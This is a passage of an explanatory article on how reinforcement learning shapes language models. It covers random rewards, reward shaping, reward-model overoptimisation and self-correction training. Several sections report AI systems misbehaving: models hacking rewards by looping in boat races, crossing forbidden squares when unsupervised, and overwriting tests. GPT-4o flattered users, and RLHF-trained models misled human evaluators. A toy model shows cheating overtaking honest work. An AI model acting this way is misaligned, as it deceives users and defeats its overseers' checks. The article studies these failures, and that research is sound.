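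Shao and colleagues attribute the spread to the limit on step size. With a margin of 20 per cent, a token that started at a probability of 2 per cent reaches the limit at 2.4 per cent. Beyond that, a lucky reward no longer raises its probability, but an unlucky one still lowers it. A token that started at 90 per cent would reach the limit at 108 per cent, which is impossible, so the limit never blocks its rise. Over many random rewards, common habits therefore grow at the expense of rare ones. When the researchers switched the limit off, the steady improvement disappeared, and individual runs got better or worse by chance.

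*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) instead attributes the gains to contamination, meaning that the model had seen the test problems in pretraining. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest in 54.6 per cent of cases, and Llama3.1-8B in 3.8 per cent, according to a summary in *Checking the Checkers* (2026). On an uncontaminated benchmark, *Reasoning or Memorization?* found stable gains only with correct rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the step limit mainly makes a model's choices less varied, and that the limit's bias is too weak to account for the improvement. In this view, stronger models benefit because random rewards do them less harm. *Checking the Checkers* calls the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and limits.

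In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found evidence that neither contamination nor answer quality fully explains the gains from random rewards. They used newly generated arithmetic problems and two checkpoints of OLMo-2, one from the end of general pretraining and one from shortly after the switch to more selective, task-focused text. Both checkpoints trained on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the later checkpoint had written the answers, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7, so the difference must come partly from the model being trained.

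The most striking figures should be read with more caution. One run's test score rose from 13.5 to 80 per cent, but it was the best of 16 runs, which gained 4.5 points on average. Choosing the best run by its test score uses information about the correct answers, which the random reward did not contain.

The coin-toss result shows that a large gain on a benchmark need not mean that the reward taught the model anything. Correct rewards still made a difference, however. OLMo2-7B improved substantially only with them, and even Qwen did clearly better with them on AIME 2025, whose problems were written after the models' training data ended. With correct rewards, Qwen's use of code reasoning rose at first too, but then declined as the model got better at solving problems in ordinary language. That shift is hard to explain as the reward amplifying the model's most common habit.

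### Longer training, harder problems

Defenders of reinforcement reply that most of these runs were too short. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) treats shrinkage and expansion as two stages of one process, and it repeats the complaint that researchers often stop after a few hundred steps. But training for longer doesn't always work. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that scores on programming contest problems dropped sharply when one run was extended. Resetting the optimiser and replacing the reference model in the KL penalty with a newer one made training stable again. Replacing the reference model also lets the policy move further from its starting point.

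Average scores can hide gains on individual problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. During ordinary training, the model became able to solve a noticeable fraction of them, both among mathematics problems like those used in training and in a separate benchmark. As training went on, losses on other problems increasingly offset these gains. Updating the model only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's, while updates on easier problems could lower it.

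A model that fails a problem eight times in a row may still be able to solve it. If it succeeds 1 per cent of the time, it will fail all eight attempts 92 per cent of the time. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found that training tends to harm performance on problems that a model can solve only by repeated sampling. Most groups of eight attempts at these problems contain no success to reinforce, while updates on other problems keep changing the shared parameters. The paper proposes holding the model close to its original probabilities on these problems and sharpening it only where correct answers already appear.

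Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, offer an explanation for the conflicting results. They began with an image classifier because they could control everything it had learned. In pretraining, the frequency of the i-th most common class was proportional to 1/i^1.2, so the most common class appeared about 16 times as often as the tenth. They then applied GRPO, with a reward of 1 for the right class.

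Reinforcement on common classes lowered the pretrained network's pass@k. Reinforcement on rare classes first raised it, but it fell again as the network began to forget the common ones. Pass@k did not fall this way in a network that started with random parameters. The more lopsided the pretraining, the longer the network took to learn the rare classes.

In language models, too, Nguyen and colleagues found that training on a mixture of problems mainly improved performance on the easy ones. Training on hard problems did the most to extend what a model could solve, but prolonged training on them made it worse at easy ones. On unfamiliar tasks a model has little to forget, so the gains show up in pass@k. In mathematics and programming, where the base model is already strong, forgetting can cancel the gains. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026)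 tries to exploit hard problems by choosing them according to what each model can solve in many attempts.

Other recent work suggests that reinforcement selects from behaviour the model already has. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training improved answers by changing output probabilities, without reshaping the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors. Nguyen and colleagues likewise found that trained models stayed close enough to their base models for a linear approximation to describe them well.

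Selection therefore explains most of the improvement in ordinary runs on familiar tasks, but the claim that reinforcement can never teach a model to solve problems its base model could not no longer fits the evidence. However, "could not" here means that the base model failed in about 256 attempts, and no finite number of failures can prove that it would never succeed.

### How the starting point decides the winner

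Selection makes it important which behaviours are common when reinforcement begins. Geodesic illustrates this with a model that has only three possible actions. Under the average policy-gradient update, the change in an action's logit is proportional to

probability of the action × (its reward − the average reward)

If two actions earn the same top reward, the more common one becomes even more likely relative to the other, as method A did in the earlier example with two correct methods. Geodesic proves that the ratio of the more common action's probability to the other's keeps growing as long as a worse action remains.

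A more worrying case has unequal rewards. Suppose a model can attempt a task honestly, cheat or fail. Cheating always earns 1, failing earns 0, and an honest attempt earns 0.8 on average because some tasks are too hard. The model starts by failing 90 per cent of the time, trying honestly 9 per cent and cheating 1 per cent, so its average reward is 0.082. The push each behaviour gets is its frequency multiplied by how far its reward exceeds that average. Honest attempts get 0.09 × 0.718 = 0.065, and cheating gets 0.01 × 0.918 = 0.009. Honest attempts grow faster because they are more common, even though they earn less.

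The advantage is temporary. Once the model tries honestly 95 per cent of the time and cheats 5 per cent, the average reward is 0.81. An honest attempt now earns slightly less than average, so its logit falls and the logit for cheating rises. In this setup, enough training always leads to cheating, and a good start only delays it. With small groups of samples, some runs that should have learned honesty first happened to sample cheating early and then kept cheating.

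Geodesic applies the same reasoning to motives. If two motives lead to identical actions in training, the reward cannot strengthen one over the other, so which one dominates depends on their initial balance. The group stresses that toy models do not prove that language models behave this way.

### Reading about cheating

One way to change the starting point for reinforcement is to change the documents a model is trained on. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a preliminary report from Anthropic, Hu, Wright and colleagues used a language model to write two sets of fictional documents, one describing Claude as often hacking its rewards and the other as never doing so. Neither set contained examples of reward hacking. They then continued pretraining several models on one set or the other, using 150 million tokens of the first and 92 million of the second.

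They then gave the models tasks that invited mild cheating, such as writing a glowing product review from a list of specifications. A response counted as reward hacking if it exaggerated the product's features or played down known faults. In the largest model, the rate rose from 4.7 to 9.1 per cent after training on the documents about a cheating Claude, and fell to 3.5 per cent after training on the others. In a version of Claude Haiku, it rose from 4.1 to 7.2 per cent after the first set and fell to 2.9 per cent after the second. One large model did not cheat more after training on documents about cheating.

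Later, more realistic training removed most of the serious effects, including attempts to overwrite the tests in programming tasks. Milder ones, such as echoing a user's politics, sometimes remained. They tended to survive reinforcement better than imitation. Hu and colleagues think this is because reinforcement relies on samples from the model itself.

Another experiment comes closest to Geodesic's picture. The researchers first trained all the models by imitation, which made reward-seeking rare, and then trained them with reinforcement in a simple environment that encouraged reward hacking. All the models hacked more, but those trained earlier on documents about a cheating Claude showed much more reward-seeking than the others. The documents had evidently left a difference that was hard to see until reinforcement acted on it.

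### A familiar character or something else?

These results fit a broader theory that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of people and later training selects one of them. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models*, an online essay, explains the theory with three imaginary writers: rude Larry, polite Bob and helpful, honest Alice. Imitation training makes the model write more like Alice and less like Larry, though it may still be able to write like Larry. If reinforcement works the same way, the finished model should still resemble a person, and knowledge about people should help predict its behaviour in new situations.

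The essay argues that reinforcement selects from existing behaviour at most when it is light. Under heavy reinforcement, a model's chain of thought can become harder to read and less faithful to its actual reasoning. Selecting one human-like character over another, such as Alice over Larry, would not cause this, since both write like people. The essay concludes that strong reinforcement builds whatever strategies earn reward, including some that match no human character. It offers no experiment showing where the change begins.

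Unreadable reasoning is evidence against the simplest version of the theory, but it doesn't show that the character has disappeared. A grader that checks only the final answer barely constrains the wording of the reasoning. That wording could drift while the model's manner towards users, which is trained separately, stays much the same. A friendly manner is also weak evidence about how the model solves a problem.

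A mild form of this drift appeared in the small Qwen model that Gandhi and colleagues trained on Countdown. At first the model commented on its attempts, with remarks like "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it dropped the comments and tried one combination after another until something worked. A person could still follow every step, but the output no longer read like someone thinking aloud.

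## Why do rewards teach something other than what was meant?

The grader in the Countdown experiment scored only the model's final answer, so the model's running commentary could disappear without lowering the score. A developer who wanted to keep the commentary would have had to score it too. Every reward leaves something out in this way, because it is a measurable substitute for what the developer intended.

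Wang and colleagues describe the omission as compression. With r\*(x, y) for the true objective and r̃(x, y) for the proxy reward, the *proxy gap* is

Δ(x, y) = r\*(x, y) − r̃(x, y)

A developer may want an answer to be true, clear, safe and honestly argued, but the grader reduces all of this to one number. Very different answers can therefore get the same score, such as a valid proof and a made-up one that reaches the same result. The mismatch between the score and what the developer wanted can come from a formula that a designer wrote, a learned grader scoring answers unlike those it was trained on, or the people whose approval the reward is based on.

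### A boat that never finished the race

CoastRunners is a motorboat racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route, but none directly for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that the company trained on these points because it assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it circled, repeatedly knocking over three targets and timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored 20 per cent more on average than human players.

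Google DeepMind (2020) treats the case as an example of reward shaping, which means paying an agent for steps on the way to a goal. Shaping makes learning easier, because a beginner that steers at random will often hit a target but hardly ever finish a race. It can also change which behaviour is best, unless the extra reward is *potential-based*. In that case the designer assigns a number Φ to every situation, and each move earns the resulting change in Φ. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the payments for a trip through situations s₀, s₁, …, s_n add up to

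(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + (Φ(s_n) − Φ(s_{n−1})) = Φ(s_n) − Φ(s₀)

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent could keep scoring by circling in a lagoon, because the targets there gave points again every time they reappeared. If the agent had instead been rewarded for changes in a potential Φ, set to its distance along the course, circling would have added nothing to its total reward, because each loop ends where it began.

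OpenAI suggested several remedies, including having the agent imitate human players and having people give feedback on its attempts. It thought a very small amount of this feedback might have prevented the circling. It also warned that a neural network used to compute rewards could give high rewards in situations that match no reasonable goal.

### The same loop in language models

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) found language models going back and forth in a simplified boat race. The race comes from their adaptation of AI Safety Gridworlds, a 2017 set of small puzzles in which an agent moves around a grid. Some of these puzzles keep two scores: an observed reward, which training can use, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designers intended.

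In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps, and it receives observed reward for crossing arrow squares in the right direction. In Absent Supervisor, the shortest route crosses a forbidden square. The agent should always avoid this square, but the observed reward includes a penalty for crossing it only when a supervisor is present.

The researchers first tested four existing models without further training. The prompt gave each model the grid as text, the symbol it controlled and the moves it could make, but did not state the goal. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps. GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped onto an arrow and off again, even after mentioning the oscillation in its reasoning.

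Reward hacking may be too strong a term for this, since nobody had told the models what the task was. Another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, raised its hidden score from −9 to 22 when it was told to complete laps, so much of its failure had come from not knowing the task. Its score was still well below the 48 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached without being told. A good hidden score can also mislead. Qwen3-235B-Thinking did well on a test of whether an agent avoids being switched off, but only because it mistook the switch-off square for an item to collect and walked into it.

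The training experiment is stronger evidence about reinforcement. Çağatan and Zhao used GRPO to train four smaller models, the 1.5-, 3-, 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct. Before training, all four scored close to the minimum and had no comparable gap between observed and hidden reward, so training created the gap. In Boat Race, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models reached an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward of about 0, because they too went back and forth over one arrow.

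In Absent Supervisor, two of the three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model ended with an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden reward of about 10. The largest model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25. It scored higher on both, but the difference between them was still about 15 points.

The reward in Boat Race, unlike the one in CoastRunners, did not favour the loop over completing laps. Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned an observed reward of 24 by completing laps, about as much as the trained models earned with their loop. The models in training found the loop first and never sampled a full lap after that, so GRPO had no laps to reinforce.

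This also explains why the fixes failed. Çağatan and Zhao tried an algorithm that gives credit to individual steps, prompts that encouraged exploration, and a longer record of past moves. They also tried a bonus for less predictable choices, which had no useful effect when small and made the output incoherent when large. The exploration prompts delayed the shortcut in Absent Supervisor but did not prevent it.

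A correct reward didn't guarantee success either. In Island Navigation, where the observed and hidden rewards are the same, most of the trained models learned to walk into the water. Every step cost a point, so attempts that ended quickly in the water scored better than long, aimless ones, and the models rarely if ever reached the real goal. In one run, the largest model learned to reach it. On a fourth puzzle, Distributional Shift, ordinary training worked well.

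Çağatan and Zhao conclude that reward hacking is a structural consequence of training capable models on imperfect rewards. Their results support a narrower claim, because the models they trained were small, each update compared only four attempts, and the largest model's runs on the two puzzles with hidden scores stopped before performance had levelled off.

### Pushing a learned judge too far

Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, so RLHF uses a reward model trained on people's comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a policy is trained harder against such a model. Asking people to check quality at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores, called the gold reward, as the truth. They labelled pairs of answers with this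 model and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. They then optimised the policy against one of the smaller models.

They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement with PPO. The other was *best-of-n* sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite. They measured how far either method had moved from the starting policy with d, the square root of the KL divergence. In both cases the gold reward first rose and then fell:

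best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − β d)

reinforcement: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

Here α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly the gain is lost. Both depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α / (2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. The following table uses the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, and assumes that the score from the smaller reward model equals d.

| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence | d | Measured reward | True reward |
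|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 150 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 0.75 |
| about 24 million | 16 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

A developer who sees only the fourth column has no sign that anything is wrong. In the real experiments, the measured reward also kept climbing, roughly linearly with d at large distances. The best-of-n formula, chosen using data up to n = 1,000, still held when tested up to n = 60,000.

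Some shortfall would occur even if the judge's errors were pure chance. Suppose that the score is true quality plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed around zero. The average true quality of answers with score x is then

x · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, answers that score 2 have an average true quality of 1. Half of the apparent gain is random error, but a higher score still means a better answer on average. Random error of this kind can't make quality fall, so Gao and colleagues infer that there is also another cause. In their survey, Wang and colleagues suggest that strong optimisation leads the policy to answers unlike those in the judge's training data, and that superficial signs of quality dominate the score for such answers.

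Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty did not change the gold reward at any given distance from the starting policy. The penalty only made training settle earlier, much as stopping the run would have done, though they caution that this result may depend on their settings.

Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak, but Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. For a reward model trained on M comparisons and a policy with a KL allowance of K, they prove in a simplified setting that

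gain in true reward ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread in true quality and p is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The reason is that comparisons can identify good answers only among those they include, and M comparisons include at most 2M answers. The best of N draws from a normal distribution beats the average by roughly σ√(2 log N), which grows very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by 40 per cent. Doubling it would take about 130 billion.

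Under this rule, the KL allowance should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. A smaller allowance leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

In tests with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge, the peak reward followed √(log M), with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest reward model (1 is a perfect fit). Log M fit almost as well, at 0.990, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. The tests had no human judges, and they selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy.

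Aouad and colleagues note that other researchers have found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *PIRA* (2025) reviews several remedies. Combining several reward models gives partial protection, while limiting how far the policy moves often prevents some possible improvement. *PIRA* proposes its own reward model because many of the newer methods are complex and hard to apply.

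### When people approve of the wrong thing

Even a perfect model of human approval would reward what people mistakenly like. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company responded on Sunday the 27th by changing the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

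OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that OpenAI combines many reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The GPT‑4o update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

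A made-up example shows how a new signal can tip the balance. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. With weight w on the thumbs signal and 1 − w on the primary one, the totals are

candid: 1 − 0.5w

flattering: 0.8 + 0.1w

The candid answer scores higher than the flattering one when w is below one third. At w = 0.3, the candid answer scores 0.85 and the flattering one 0.83. At w = 0.4, the scores are 0.80 and 0.84, so the update favours flattery even though neither signal has changed.

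OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately. OpenAI published no experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs signal. It also suspected that the chatbot's memory of past conversations made flattery worse in some cases.

OpenAI repeated the error in the reward when it decided to release the update. The small group of users who tried the update liked it, and it did well on automated tests, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well.

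People can spot flattery if they look for it, but approval is a worse guide when they can't tell whether an answer is right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on approval makes wrong answers harder to catch. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers recruited 35 people to judge the reading answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. They compared answers from before and after training with PPO.

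| Task and training reward | Rise in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for this task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, the two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers barely became more correct. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. Those judging programs spent slightly more time and wrote slightly more tests for the trained model, so they had not become careless.

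After training, the model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, yet they often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often.

The reading results have not held up well. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the original code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. The code cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 per cent of examples lacked the information needed to determine the answer. Without that information, a model can't learn to answer correctly and can only learn to be more persuasive. When they fixed the bugs in the experiment with the general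 reward model, they found no evidence of learned deception, and training appeared to make the answers much more accurate.

Chandna and colleagues reran only that experiment, so the programming result still stands. However, the programming experiment rewarded passing two easy tests, chosen because the students tended to check programs in a similar way, instead of using a model of human preferences. The result is therefore good evidence that training with a weak check produces programs that pass weak checks, but poorer evidence about ordinary RLHF. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

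### Goblins outside their habitat

OpenAI unintentionally rewarded its models for mentioning goblins. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and use of "gremlin" rose by 52 per cent. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and it led investigators to a setting called "Nerdy", which users could select to get a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of "goblin", or nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

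The instructions for Nerdy asked for playful language, which explains part of this. To find the rest of the explanation, OpenAI compared answers that mentioned goblins or other creatures with answers to the same task that didn't. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with creatures higher.

OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were in the prompt. But as mentions of goblins rose in those samples during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the instructions. This can happen because the model uses the same parameters in both cases. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which the model learns the habit again from its own answers, because developers often use those answers as examples for later imitation training and some of them may mention goblins. OpenAI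 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the imitation data for GPT-5.5. Its wider investigation found the same habit with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI does not report retraining a model without the Nerdy reward, which would have been the clearest test of the explanation. Still, the comparison of answers to the same task links the habit to one reward, which is better evidence than the company offered for what caused the flattering update.

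### Can developers just patch the faults?

Developers fixed several of these faults once they found them. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update within days and said it would add flattery tests to its release checks. It retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered the training data. Correcting the code changed the outcome of the reading experiment. These fixes fit the view that reward hacking is a collection of engineering mistakes, which better graders will steadily reduce.

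Wang and colleagues disagree, arguing that any grader simple enough to use must leave out part of what people want, and that strong training leads models to exploit whatever it leaves out. As developers update both the model and the grader, the two can also develop the same blind spots, so fixing one fault still leaves others to be found. The history of human feedback fits this argument. OpenAI proposed it in 2016 as a remedy for bad reward formulas, but later blamed a signal drawn from such feedback for flattery.

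In 2022, Joar Skalse and colleagues showed theoretically that, apart from trivial cases, a proxy reward is immune to hacking only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true objective, according to Aouad and colleagues' summary. No practical grader will meet that standard. But the result covers every possible policy, while a training run reaches only some of them, so a grader with known faults may still be good enough for a particular run.

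The evidence is less clear for another claim by Wang and colleagues, that more capable models make the problem worse. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that true reward peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy for both, with almost the same gap between measured and true reward. But these were small models writing single answers. An agent that can edit files has more ways to cheat, including changing the tests used to grade it.

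Patching also depends on someone noticing the fault in time. GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found out why its models kept mentioning goblins, and it used such words more than GPT-5.4 had, although it never offered the Nerdy personality. By then, OpenAI's quickest remedy in Codex, its programming tool, was a written instruction to suppress them. The instruction does not remove the habit from the model's parameters, and OpenAI published a command that deletes the instruction for users who want the goblin references back.

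## Why is self-correction hard to reward?

Developers first tried to get language models to correct their own mistakes by asking them to look again, much as OpenAI used a written instruction to suppress the goblins in Codex. This often made the answers worse. Training models to correct themselves is also difficult, partly because "self-correction" covers several abilities, and each gives a grader different evidence.

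A model can correct itself by repairing a miscalculated answer, abandoning a plan that cannot work, or reporting that it broke a rule or invented a figure.

| Ability | What a grader can check | What usually escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing a wrong answer | Whether each version is right | Whether the model found the error or merely guessed again |
| Abandoning a wrong course of action | The final result and the record of actions | Whether carrying on would have worked |
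| Reporting one's own fault | What the report admits | Faults that the grader has missed too |

### Asking for a second attempt

Jie Huang and colleagues (2023) reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models often made their answers worse when asked to revise them without outside feedback. Some earlier studies had found the opposite. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, attributed much of the disagreement to method. Some of the earlier studies had used the correct answer during revision, which a user would not have. Another had started with prompts so weak that they left a lot of room for improvement.

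Kumar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, measured the effect on 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Gemini 1.5 Flash attempted each problem once. The researchers then told it that its solution might contain an error, and asked it to correct any error and rewrite the solution. They used the same message whether the solution was right or wrong. Accuracy fell from 52.6 per cent on the first attempt to 41.4 per cent on the second. The model corrected about a tenth of its wrong answers but changed almost a third of its right answers to wrong ones.

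The more accurate a model's first answers are, the smaller the share of right answers it can spoil before revision does more harm than good. If a model gets 90 per cent of problems right at first and repairs a tenth of its mistakes, it gains one percentage point. It loses that gain if it also spoils just over 1 per cent of its right answers. Learning when to leave an answer alone is therefore at least as important as learning how to fix one.

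### Why examples of correction were not enough

One possible remedy is to train the model on examples of good revisions. Kumar and colleagues collected many pairs of attempts from Gemini and used them to build training sets in two ways. The first, based on a method called STaR, kept only the pairs in which a wrong answer became right. The second, Pair-SFT, matched wrong answers with right answers to the same problem, even if the model had never revised one into the other. They also tried each method with added examples in which both answers were right.

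| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR with right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT with right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

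(The last two columns give shares of all 500 problems. SCoRe, short for Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning, is the method that Kumar and colleagues went on to develop.)

The basic STaR training examples never showed a model keeping a correct first answer, and the trained model continued to change correct answers to wrong ones. Adding examples of correct answers being kept made this less common, but the model also fixed fewer wrong answers. When Pair-SFT training included such examples, the second attempt never changed a wrong answer to a correct one or a correct answer to a wrong one.

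The examples were also weak because they contained mistakes the model made before training. Kumar and colleagues tracked how well a Pair-SFT model corrected a fixed set of old first attempts and attempts it had just written. It got steadily better at correcting the old attempts but worse at correcting the new ones. Reinforcement avoids this problem because the model always practises on its current mistakes.

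### How reinforcement collapses into changing nothing

Kumar and colleagues first tried the simplest form of reinforcement, in which the model makes two attempts and earns a reward of 1 if the second is right. Both attempts improved, but the second did not improve more than the first. As before, the model soon stopped changing its answers.

Two strategies can earn full marks on the training problems under this reward. The model can learn to find and fix mistakes, or it can learn to give its best answer straight away and repeat it. Only the first would help with an unfamiliar problem that the model gets wrong at first.

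Before training, Gemini made more than three correct answers wrong for every wrong answer it corrected, so repeating its first answer earned more reward on average than changing it. Training therefore makes the model change its answers less often before it has learned to change them well, which leaves few successful corrections to reinforce.

### SCoRe, stage by stage

SCoRe tries to break this pattern in two stages. In the first, the model earns reward only for the second attempt, while a strong KL penalty holds the first attempt close to what the original model would have written. The algorithm maximises

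average r₂ − β₂ · KL(first attempt, compared with the original model)

where r₂ is 1 if the second attempt is right and 0 if it is wrong. For MATH, β₂ was 0.1, ten times the ordinary KL penalty that applied to the rest of training. The model can hardly raise its reward by improving the first attempt, so it has to make the second one different and better. The purpose of this stage is only to produce a better starting point, since deliberately keeping first attempts weak would make a poor final model.

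The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for improvement. The total is

r₁ + r₂ + a(r₂ − r₁)

less the ordinary KL penalty. Kumar and colleagues set a to 10. A repair earns a bonus of 10, spoiling a right answer costs 10, and leaving correctness unchanged has no effect on the bonus.

On MATH, the trained model improved from 60.0 per cent on the first attempt to 64.4 per cent on the second. Kumar and colleagues call this the first significantly positive result for self-correction without outside feedback. A Gemini 1.0 Pro model trained the same way on programming problems went from 52.4 to 64.6 per cent on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. The untrained model went from 53.7 to 56.7 per cent.

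Leaving out or replacing parts of the method lowered accuracy on the second MATH attempt. Accuracy was 61.4 per cent without the first stage, 62.6 per cent without the bonus, and 58.4 per cent with STaR instead of reinforcement in the second stage.

The fairest comparison is with a model trained by reinforcement to answer once, since a user could simply take its first answer, which was right 61.8 per cent of the time. SCoRe's second attempt gains 2.6 points over that, or 13 problems out of 500, and needs about twice as much text. But Kumar and colleagues also compared methods by allowing each 32 solutions per problem, and found that revisions helped more than extra fresh attempts. Taking the most common of 32 independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 per cent, while writing 16 and revising each once raised it by 10.5 per cent. When the model kept revising for ten attempts, accuracy rose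 only slightly after the second and then levelled off.

### Can the bonus pay for mistakes?

A bonus for improvement may encourage a poor first attempt. The middle columns of the table below show the total reward for both attempts, without a bonus and with SCoRe's bonus.

| First and second attempt | No bonus | Bonus for the change between attempts | Bonus for the first attempt as well |
|---|---|---|---|
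| Wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, right | 1 | 1 + a | 1 + a |
| Right, wrong | 1 | 1 − a | 1 |
| Right, right | 2 | 2 | 2 + a |

If the algorithm credits the first attempt with the whole total, a deliberate mistake followed by a repair earns more reward than two right answers whenever a is greater than 1. At a = 10, the mistake and repair earn 11, while two right answers earn 2. If the model never spoils a right answer and repairs its deliberate mistakes with probability q, making the mistake earns more on average when q(1 + a) is greater than 2. At a = 10, the model needs to repair only just over 18 per cent of its deliberate mistakes.

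The reward in the last column removes the incentive by counting the first attempt as an improvement too. The model starts with no answer, which counts as 0, so the first attempt earns a bonus of a(r₁ − 0). The two bonuses add up to a·r₂, so two right answers earn one point more than a wrong answer followed by a right one, however large a is.

This is reward shaping, the technique that went wrong in the boat race. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved which bonuses are safe in every task. If a move takes the agent from situation s to situation s′, the bonus has to be

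F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ is again the potential, and γ is the *discount factor*, which sets how much a later reward counts towards an earlier action. Adding such a bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. A bonus of any other form changes the best policy in at least one task.

In the table's last column, γ is 1 and the potential is a times the correctness of the latest answer. The theorem also requires the potential to return to a fixed value, usually zero, when an episode ends. That would subtract a·r₂ and make the totals match the "no bonus" column. Without that subtraction, the bonus gives extra weight to the final answer, which could change the best policy if, for example, a rough first draft led to better second attempts.

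The theorem also implies that a bonus cannot break a tie between best policies, such as the one under Kumar and colleagues' first reward, if it never changes which policy is best. This kind of bonus may still help by giving reward sooner after the action that earned it, but it cannot make fixing mistakes more valuable than getting things right the first time.

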